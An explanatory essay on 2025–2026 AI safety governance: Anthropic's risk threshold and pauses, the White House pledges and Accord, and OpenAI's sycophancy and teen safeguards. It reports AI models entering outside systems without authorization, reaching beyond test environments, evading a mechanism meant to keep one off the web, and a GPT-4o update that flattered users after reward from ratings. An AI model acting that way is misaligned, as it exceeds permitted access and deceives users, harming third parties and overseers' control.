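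Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026) under these rules in August. In the 186-page report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low." ai.rud.is observed that Anthropic was also less sure than before about automated research, because its models now scored near the maximum on its best task-based tests. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, regretted that the Trust had not used its new power to request an outside review.

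The nonprofit METR reviewed the report anyway, because Anthropic had invited it to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic and METR had looked at much the same private evidence, so even with the rewritten threshold, careful readers could disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

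Five days later Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, in an amendment to the prospectus for its public share sale. Federal law makes a company liable if its prospectus misleads investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the announcement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had said that the model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

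The announcement is some evidence for the argument about incentives. While crossing a research threshold could have meant a pause, Anthropic kept finding that its models had not quite crossed one. Nine months after removing that consequence, it declared the threshold met based on a forecast, before any single model had clearly passed. Its models had improved in the meantime, so the policy change cannot fully explain the declaration. The public also gained less from the declaration than it would have under the old rules, which would have required Anthropic to take on new duties or openly use the escape clause. Instead, the declaration activated a list of plans, much of which Anthropic was already carrying out.

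### Pauses that no rule required

Frontier developers stopped some of their work in 2026, though Anthropic had no promise like its 2023 one in force when it did so. OpenAI paused first, and in August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). From September 20 to October 1, it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the resulting changes. The company now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

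On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Unlike the September pause, which had a visible cause and ended with a specific repair, this delay was not prompted by any incident, he wrote. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

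Along with the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up, according to CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). These measures cost money and diverted skilled staff, and they count against the suspicion that a company without a binding promise will never slow down.

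Still, the old policy said in advance what kind of safeguard would end a pause. Amodei gave two aims, better security and better alignment, and kept the right to judge whether Anthropic had achieved them. Outsiders also cannot easily check that anything stopped. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it. That is a reasonable hope, since Anthropic promises not to stop its staff from raising safety concerns in public, but the public's protection would then depend on a whistleblower.

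The essay also included a measure that Amodei called an experiment. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build its successor. Amodei wants a law imposing a similar wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, on every frontier developer.

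*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the sentences that announce the 14-day wait. They give its length, scope and purpose, but no quantity to measure, no comparison and no date for publishing a result. Anthropic could count the dangerous behaviors that testers find during the two weeks and would otherwise have missed, estimate how much the wait slows research, or record how often teams ask for exceptions. Any of these measures would help legislators who are considering a longer wait. Without one, the wait is a precaution with a trial period, and a company could end it without having to show that the wait had failed.

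### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has a computer model of AI "takeoff," the period in which AI systems take over more and more of the research that improves them. The group uses it to estimate how much later certain milestones would arrive if a company or government slowed one part of the process. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a separate run of the same model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

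| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
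| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

On these figures, a six-week (42-day) delay postpones dangerous capabilities by no more than about seven percent of that time, mainly because Anthropic put off one training run but continued its research. Its staff can use the six weeks to find better methods for that run. The 14-day wait causes a longer delay because it recurs with each new model, but researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that Anthropic needs six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Even if all research stopped during every wait, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days.

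These estimates are forecasts of unprecedented events. Lifland's figures are medians, the results for the longer wait vary widely, and he thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect of the training delay. Gould and Bostock's results do not independently confirm his, since both rely on the same model. The estimates also leave out the security work that Anthropic says the delay is for. Six weeks of that work might be very valuable if it prevented the theft of the weights, even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule. Judging this would require knowing how secure the weights were in November and how secure they are in January, which only Anthropic can measure.

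Amodei defends six weeks as a substantial sacrifice because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is another use of the collective action argument. He still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland's group draws the opposite conclusion from the race and would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown between the two countries.

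On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The statement's organizers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to the center's newsletter.

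The statement could not compel an answer, and investors were not deterred. ABC News reports that the share sale raised $81 billion, the most on record. On November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay, the shares rose by 15.9 percent. Many things affect a share price on a single day, but shareholders evidently did not punish the company for slowing down. They had also not punished it for giving up the promise that might have forced it to slow down.

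## Pledges made to the White House in 2023 and 2026

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because its rivals had made no such promise. A pledge made jointly by all the leading developers might avoid this problem. Presidents Joe Biden, in 2023, and Donald Trump, in 2026, each brought AI companies together to make joint pledges. These pledges were public and voluntary, with no law requiring them and no set penalty for breaking them. A joint pledge helps with the problem of competition only if each company can tell whether the others are keeping it.

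### The eight commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on September 12. Apple joined in July 2024, which brought the number of signers to sixteen.

The companies promised to have internal and external testers attack new models before release, looking for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They would share information about risks with governments and one another, protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and insiders, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. They would develop watermarks or other ways for users to recognize AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on their models' capabilities and failures. They also promised to prioritize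 research on social risks such as discrimination, and to build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than existing ones such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Several of the September signers mainly sold business software and might never build such a model. The text set no deadlines or penalties and assigned nobody to check compliance. The only regular reporting commitment was to publish information about significant new models.

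The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that began to replace the commitments by requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The commitments were still in place when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

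The promise to publish reports soon proved hard to enforce. *Fortune* reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report. Google had labeled the release experimental, and it published a short report some weeks after the public began using the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card that same month, saying the model was not at the frontier. Both companies could argue that they had kept the commitment, since it covered only "significant" public releases within its scope. But each company was interpreting its own promise, and no one had the authority to overrule its interpretation.

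Breaking a pledge carries some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a firm that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have. It would be much harder to prove that a company had failed to "prioritize" research.

### Scoring the promises from public evidence

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues tried to measure compliance two years after the first signing. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each of the sixteen companies on its public disclosures about its conduct.

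The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54 percent, so even they disclosed only about half of what the rubric called for.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may have excellent security or none at all. Companies have a good reason not to describe their defenses to potential thieves, though they could still announce that an outside auditor had inspected them. Other low scores may partly reflect the narrow scope of the commitments, or that some firms have no weights of their own to guard because they build their products on another company's model.

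High scores are also uncertain, because a published policy does not prove that staff follow it. In September 2026, the *New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI had scored highest, and no rubric based on public documents could have detected the executives' conduct beforehand.

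Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose, unprompted and in a form others can verify, how they meet each commitment, and that future pledges should be more specific. The 2023 commitments lacked such detail, which made them a poor policy experiment. Sixteen companies accepted the same rules, which could have allowed an informative comparison. But nobody had decided in advance what to measure, so the researchers had to devise a measure afterwards from what the companies had chosen to publish.

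### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The second pledge followed a summer of alarming disclosures. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems without authorization during tests, and Meta and OpenAI reported that models of theirs had reached beyond their test environments. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signers as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI. (The White House now lists Musk's company as SpaceX.)

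The text, which fills one page without the signatures, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
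2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

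| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Seven companies in July, eight in September, Apple in 2024 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Main promises | Test models, share information on risks, protect weights, label AI content, report on models, study social risks | Set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
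| Who learns the results | The public, through reports on significant new models, as well as governments and other companies | The company's board |
| Deadlines | None | None at signing, first dates agreed in December |
| Penalty | None | None |
| Link to law | The pledge lasts until similar regulations take effect | The signers accept that law may follow |

All of the six companies except xAI had also signed in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon signed the first pledge but not the second, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. The Accord puts no burden on companies that do not sign, so it only partly removes the competitive pressure on the signatories.

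The Accord is better than the 2023 pledge in that compliance is easier to check. Anyone with access can find out whether a company has an auditor and a board committee, but it is hard to say whether it has "invested" enough in security, as the 2023 text required. However, the companies promised to publish less than before. None of the Accord's four layers requires them to publish an audit or tell the public about a failure. Zuckerberg told reporters that auditors would report to the companies' boards, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

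A board can be a demanding forum in Bovens's sense, because it can question executives and dismiss them. But directors answer to shareholders, and if a stray model enters a hospital's network, the hospital has no representative on the committee. Some boards also have less power over executives. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

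Zuckerberg was also the Accord's main author. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, pieces together the story from reports in Semafor and Politico. The idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and sent a draft to the other executives, and Huang and administration officials helped shape the text before the lunch. The process took about a week, and speed is one of the advantages that Frazier and Ball see in private governance. But the head of one company drafted the rules for all of them, and the public first saw the text after everyone had signed it.

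Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei and Zuckerberg described it more modestly as a start. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the six companies already had several of the recommended practices, which had not always worked. In August OpenAI had disclosed that a model behind a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had got around an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. If a company already has most of the four layers, outsiders will struggle to tell what the Accord has changed.

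### The first deadlines

The Accord gained some deadlines after Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told AI companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." Its members met the six companies on December 3. By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

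The promise about the boards is less firm. Each company "will aim to have" its independent committee meet by January 31 to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These dates improve on the 2023 pledges, because in January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be newsworthy. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also write their own internal standards. A company could meet every date by naming a team, signing a contract, announcing a plan and adopting its own standard, without changing how it trains or tests any model.

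### Grades for companies that keep undemanding promises

A company could fully comply with a pledge and still be unsafe if the pledge requires too little. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, instead collects evidence on a list of indicators from public documents and a voluntary company questionnaire. Outside experts then grade each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

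In the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D–. No company scored above a D on existential safety.

OpenAI scored 83 percent in one assessment and a C+ in another months later. The results are compatible because Wang and colleagues measured how far companies had kept their promises, while the Index experts judged whether companies' actions were adequate. The Index grades depend more on opinion, and experts chosen by a different organization might have graded more generously. Like the earlier scores, the grades also tend to be low for companies that say little about their safety work, whether or not that work is good.

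The grades predate the Accord, so they do not measure its effects, but they show how much its signers differed when they signed. Five of the six companies appear in the Index, with grades from C+ to D. All of them can now tell customers and legislators that they have accepted the same four layers of control.

### The chemical industry's experience

Researchers know much more about the effects of such pledges in an older industry, chemicals. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies collapsed. The American industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a program called Responsible Care, which required members to accept a set of principles and adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. The association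 could expel members that ignored the codes, but in the program's first decade it expelled none for doing so and did not require outside inspections.

King and Lenox (2000) tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, a period covering years before and after the program began. They totaled each facility's toxic chemical releases, weighted by toxicity, and compared the result with the amount expected for a facility of its size and industry. Firms whose plants released more than expected counted as poor performers. King and Lenox then examined which firms belonged to the program and whether members improved faster than other firms.

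Members of Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than other firms before they joined, and they did not improve faster afterward. King and Lenox found evidence that they improved more slowly than nonmembers. Emissions fell across the industry in those years, so a member could truthfully advertise its progress, but the comparison with nonmembers suggests that Responsible Care did not cause it.

This was not a randomized trial. Companies joined the trade association for many reasons, and large, well-known firms may differ from the rest in ways the data do not capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later addressed part of this problem in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by comparing plants owned by participants with statistically similar plants owned by other firms between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent.

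An example with invented figures shows how a pledge can attract weak performers. Suppose that joining a program brings a company goodwill worth $20 million, and that keeping the program's promises costs $10 million. A member that keeps the promises gains $10 million overall, while one that changes nothing gains the full $20 million as long as nobody finds out. A company with a poor reputation may also gain more goodwill from joining than a trusted one, and it would have to spend more to keep the promises. It would then have the strongest reasons both to join and to cheat. As the worst companies join, membership becomes less valuable to the better ones.

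With the same figures, if an auditor catches one cheat in five, honesty becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds $50 million, because a one-in-five chance of losing $50 million costs $10 million on average. With better audits, the penalty could be smaller. If there is no audit or no penalty, cheating pays more.

Evidence from other programs supports this reasoning. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared programs run by four trade associations and found that a credible threat of expulsion can keep weak performers from joining in large numbers. Responsible Care later began requiring certification by outside auditors.

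Penalties may not have to be severe. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. They call the standard a "weak sword" because a facility must pass outside audits to be certified but need not publish the results. Among about 3,000 American facilities, certified facilities still reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones.

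That is the best argument for the Accord, which also combines outside audits with no duty to publish. But ISO 14001 auditors work to a detailed common standard, and a facility that fails can lose its certificate. The Accord's signers have not yet agreed on a standard and hold no certificate that could be withdrawn. The facilities that Potoski and Prakash studied were also subject to the Clean Air Act, so their result concerns certification that supplements binding law.

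Since the late 1980s, a federal statute has required American factories to report their toxic releases every year, and the government publishes the figures. Without these mandatory disclosures from both members and non-members, King and Lenox could not have discovered that Responsible Care was failing. No comparable federal register records how often AI models break into other people's computers or help with a crime, so researchers can't repeat the study for AI and would struggle to tell a successful pledge from a failed one.

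### Federal tests under unpublished rules

Government could supply the missing checks, and to some extent it has tried. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The companies took part voluntarily, but the institutes published joint reports on their methods and findings.

In 2026 the White House chose a more secretive arrangement. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. Three months later the framework was still not public. On September 9 a coalition of AI policy advocates asked Trump to release it. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praised the administration's efforts but objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. The coalition wrote that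 the framework "must be public and should be developed in a transparent manner."

There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A report on how a model helped testers design a pathogen would be dangerous, and companies are more willing to hand over unreleased models if their rivals cannot read the results. But these reasons apply much less to the rules than to the findings. The government could disclose which kinds of model it reviews, what it tests for and what happens when a model does badly, without helping terrorists. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews are strict or a formality, or whether officials treat all companies alike.

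In its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House also takes credit for an earlier order against the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that varying state laws create. Frazier makes a similar complaint about New York. But Frazier's Texan can at least read New York's law, whereas the terms of the federal review are secret, so her vote in federal elections gives her little control over it. Frazier's proposal to entitle a public body to the results of company experiments would have the same problem, because the body might keep the results secret.

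OpenAI, which has signed both pledges, said in its June 2026 blueprint for federal AI policy that decisions of this kind belong to representative government. In September its president signed the Accord, which starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." The two positions are compatible if the Accord is a stopgap until Congress acts, but the signers set no date for a law to replace it.

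## OpenAI's safeguards for users in distress and for teenagers

When companies signed the 2023 White House commitments, nobody had settled how to measure compliance. Chatbot safeguards are easier to measure because a company can change how its chatbot answers, observe how hundreds of millions of people respond, and undo the change within days. For this reason, Frazier expects companies' scale to give them better data than states have. OpenAI has repeatedly changed how ChatGPT treats users who are distressed or under eighteen, and has published some of the results.

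### An update that users liked

In late April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained the failure in unusual detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers using several "reward signals." The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, and people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

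OpenAI then ran its usual checks. Automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company reviews their ratings, preferences and usage. The only warnings came from expert testers, who chat with each new model at length before release. Some said that the model felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the good test results against the testers' unquantified concerns, and it released the model because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

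The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

No legislature could have reversed a mistake that quickly, so Frazier is right about speed. But the A/B test measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery. Testing the model on all of ChatGPT's weekly users, of whom there were 500 million at the time according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, would not have fixed that flaw. Customers' freedom to leave is also a weak protection here, because people have little reason to switch from a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them.

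In its account of the failure, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block future releases over behavior problems, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also promised to announce subtle updates, having not announced this one in advance because it expected users to notice little difference. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI now listens to testers' concerns, but one change was visible by October, when it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

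### Counting rare conversations

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common such conversations are and how much the model had improved.

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of each kind of distress and good and bad ways to respond. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave advice. OpenAI used the taxonomies to train the model and measure the results. It estimated how the model's responses had changed in real conversations, asked clinicians to compare responses to difficult conversations, and ran automated tests on more than 1,000 especially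 challenging conversations for each kind of distress.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired responses, real conversations | Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings | Responses that passed the automated test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicidal thinking | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
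| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

For suicidal thinking, the share of users includes only those who showed explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes those with implicit signs. The three groups of users overlap.

The shares are tiny, but 0.15 percent of even April's 500 million weekly ChatGPT users would be 750,000 people a week. Legislators had no comparable estimate before OpenAI published this one, and no law required OpenAI to publish it.

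OpenAI acknowledges that the estimates are fragile, because even rare detection errors can distort the count of something rare. Its figure for psychosis and mania, for example, is 7 users in every 10,000. If 5 of those 7 were false alarms, only 2 of the flagged users would show real signs, though the detector could also have missed others. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve and that later measurements may not be comparable with these, so a lower share next year would not necessarily mean that fewer users were in distress.

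OpenAI's headline claim was that undesired responses had become 65 to 80 percent less common. This figure is based on the real conversations, with the version of GPT-5 released in August as the baseline. The clinicians saw smaller improvements of 39 to 52 percent, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, so their result can't be used to check the headline claim.

OpenAI also left out how common undesired responses had been in real conversations, so parents and regulators cannot tell how many remained after the 65 percent fall. The rate could have dropped from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. If 750,000 people each received one relevant response in a week, about 26,000 responses would be undesired at the 3.5 percent rate and about 2,600 at the 0.35 percent rate.

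A model trained and graded with the same taxonomies can also learn to satisfy them without becoming more helpful to a person in crisis, especially if the taxonomies are wrong. The clinicians provided a partial check, but they agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had each chosen by coin toss. OpenAI did not say whether the clinicians who rated the responses were separate from those who had written ideal answers.

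Most importantly, OpenAI measured the model's responses but not what happened to users after reading them. A response that follows every guideline may not persuade a user to call a friend or a doctor. OpenAI also did not describe a comparison group of similar users who kept the old model over the same weeks. It had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and added break reminders, so any improvement in users' wellbeing would have had several possible causes.

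Outsiders could not repeat the analysis because they had neither the conversations nor the detector. OpenAI has a strong reason to keep the conversations private, but it could still have published its error rates and the number of undesired responses, or let clinicians it had not recruited apply their own definitions to a random sample of the conversations inside the company.

### Parental controls and age prediction

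In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to it. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Also in August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could break down in long conversations and that content sometimes got through because a classifier underestimated its severity. In September it introduced parental controls.

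ChatGPT's parental controls are optional. To use them, parents need their own ChatGPT account, which they link to their child's by an email invitation, as Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls* explains. They can then limit sensitive content, turn off features such as image generation and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. OpenAI also notifies them if it detects signs of acute distress. These notifications do not protect teenagers whose parents have not linked an account, however serious the conversation.

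These notifications were slow at first. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* describes a November 2025 test by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. Testers sent explicit messages about suicide and self-harm, and the alerts took at least 24 hours to arrive. The article also quotes the child safety advocate Josh Golin, who wanted "hard numbers" on how many chats OpenAI flags, how many people review them and how long each review takes.

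Other safeguards depend on knowing who is a child. In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model to predict which accounts belong to people under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model's predictions are based on how old the account is, when the user is usually active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. If the company is unsure, it applies the safer settings, which reduce exposure to material such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. Adults wrongly classified as teenagers can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification service.

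The announcement gave no error rate, although any such system must trade off missing minors against wrongly flagging adults. Suppose that 100,000 of a million accounts belong to minors. A system that catches 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults would miss 10,000 minors and put 45,000 adults in the teen version, a third of its users. A system that flags people less readily might wrongly flag only 1 percent of adults, or 9,000 people, but catch only 60 percent of the minors and miss 40,000. Which system is better depends on how much inconvenience and loss of privacy adults should bear to protect more minors. OpenAI made that choice alone, and nobody else can tell what it chose without the error rates.

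There is evidence of both errors, but not of how common they are. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) reported complaints from adults stuck in the teen version, some of whom resented having to provide more personal data to prove their age. Common Sense Media later found the opposite error when its testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version, even after the testers told ChatGPT they were thirteen and it acknowledged this. These accounts may have been harder to classify than most, since testers may not use ChatGPT at the hours or in the ways real teenagers do, but a direct statement of age is about as strong a signal as OpenAI can expect to get.

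### Two tests of ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI combined its protections into ChatGPT for Teens. It turns this version on automatically for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom it estimates to be under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the teen version adds study tools, break reminders and parental notifications about eating disorders. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI also promised to "measure and publish what we are learning."

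OpenAI reported its first results on October 7 in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and under 2 percent chatted for more than three hours straight, according to a Reuters story published by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

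The last figure doesn't measure the reminders' effect, because many of those conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. The reminders did a great deal if only 10 percent would have ended without them, but very little if 45 percent would have. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding the reminder from a small random group and comparing that group with the rest.

The average also hides the users parents worry about most. If 985 of 1,000 teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and the other 15 used it for four hours, the average would be about 13.5 minutes, and only 1.5 percent would exceed three hours. Both of OpenAI's statements would be true of this group. A report on the product's safety would have to describe what happens to those 15 teenagers.

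On the same day, Common Sense Media published its own test, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). Its staff had run a large set of prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch they repeated the prompts on the same kinds of accounts, for a total of more than 4,000. Some accounts belonged to supposed 13-year-olds with a linked parent, and others to supposed 17-year-olds without one, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

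Some protections worked, including ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual role play. But testers who discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts received no parental alerts. They received alerts only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. After the launch, ChatGPT also did not refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe for them.

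OpenAI answered that linking a parent's account can take hours and that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked long enough and still had not produced timely alerts. OpenAI's logs should show when each account was linked and when each alert went out, so an outsider with access to them could probably settle the dispute quickly.

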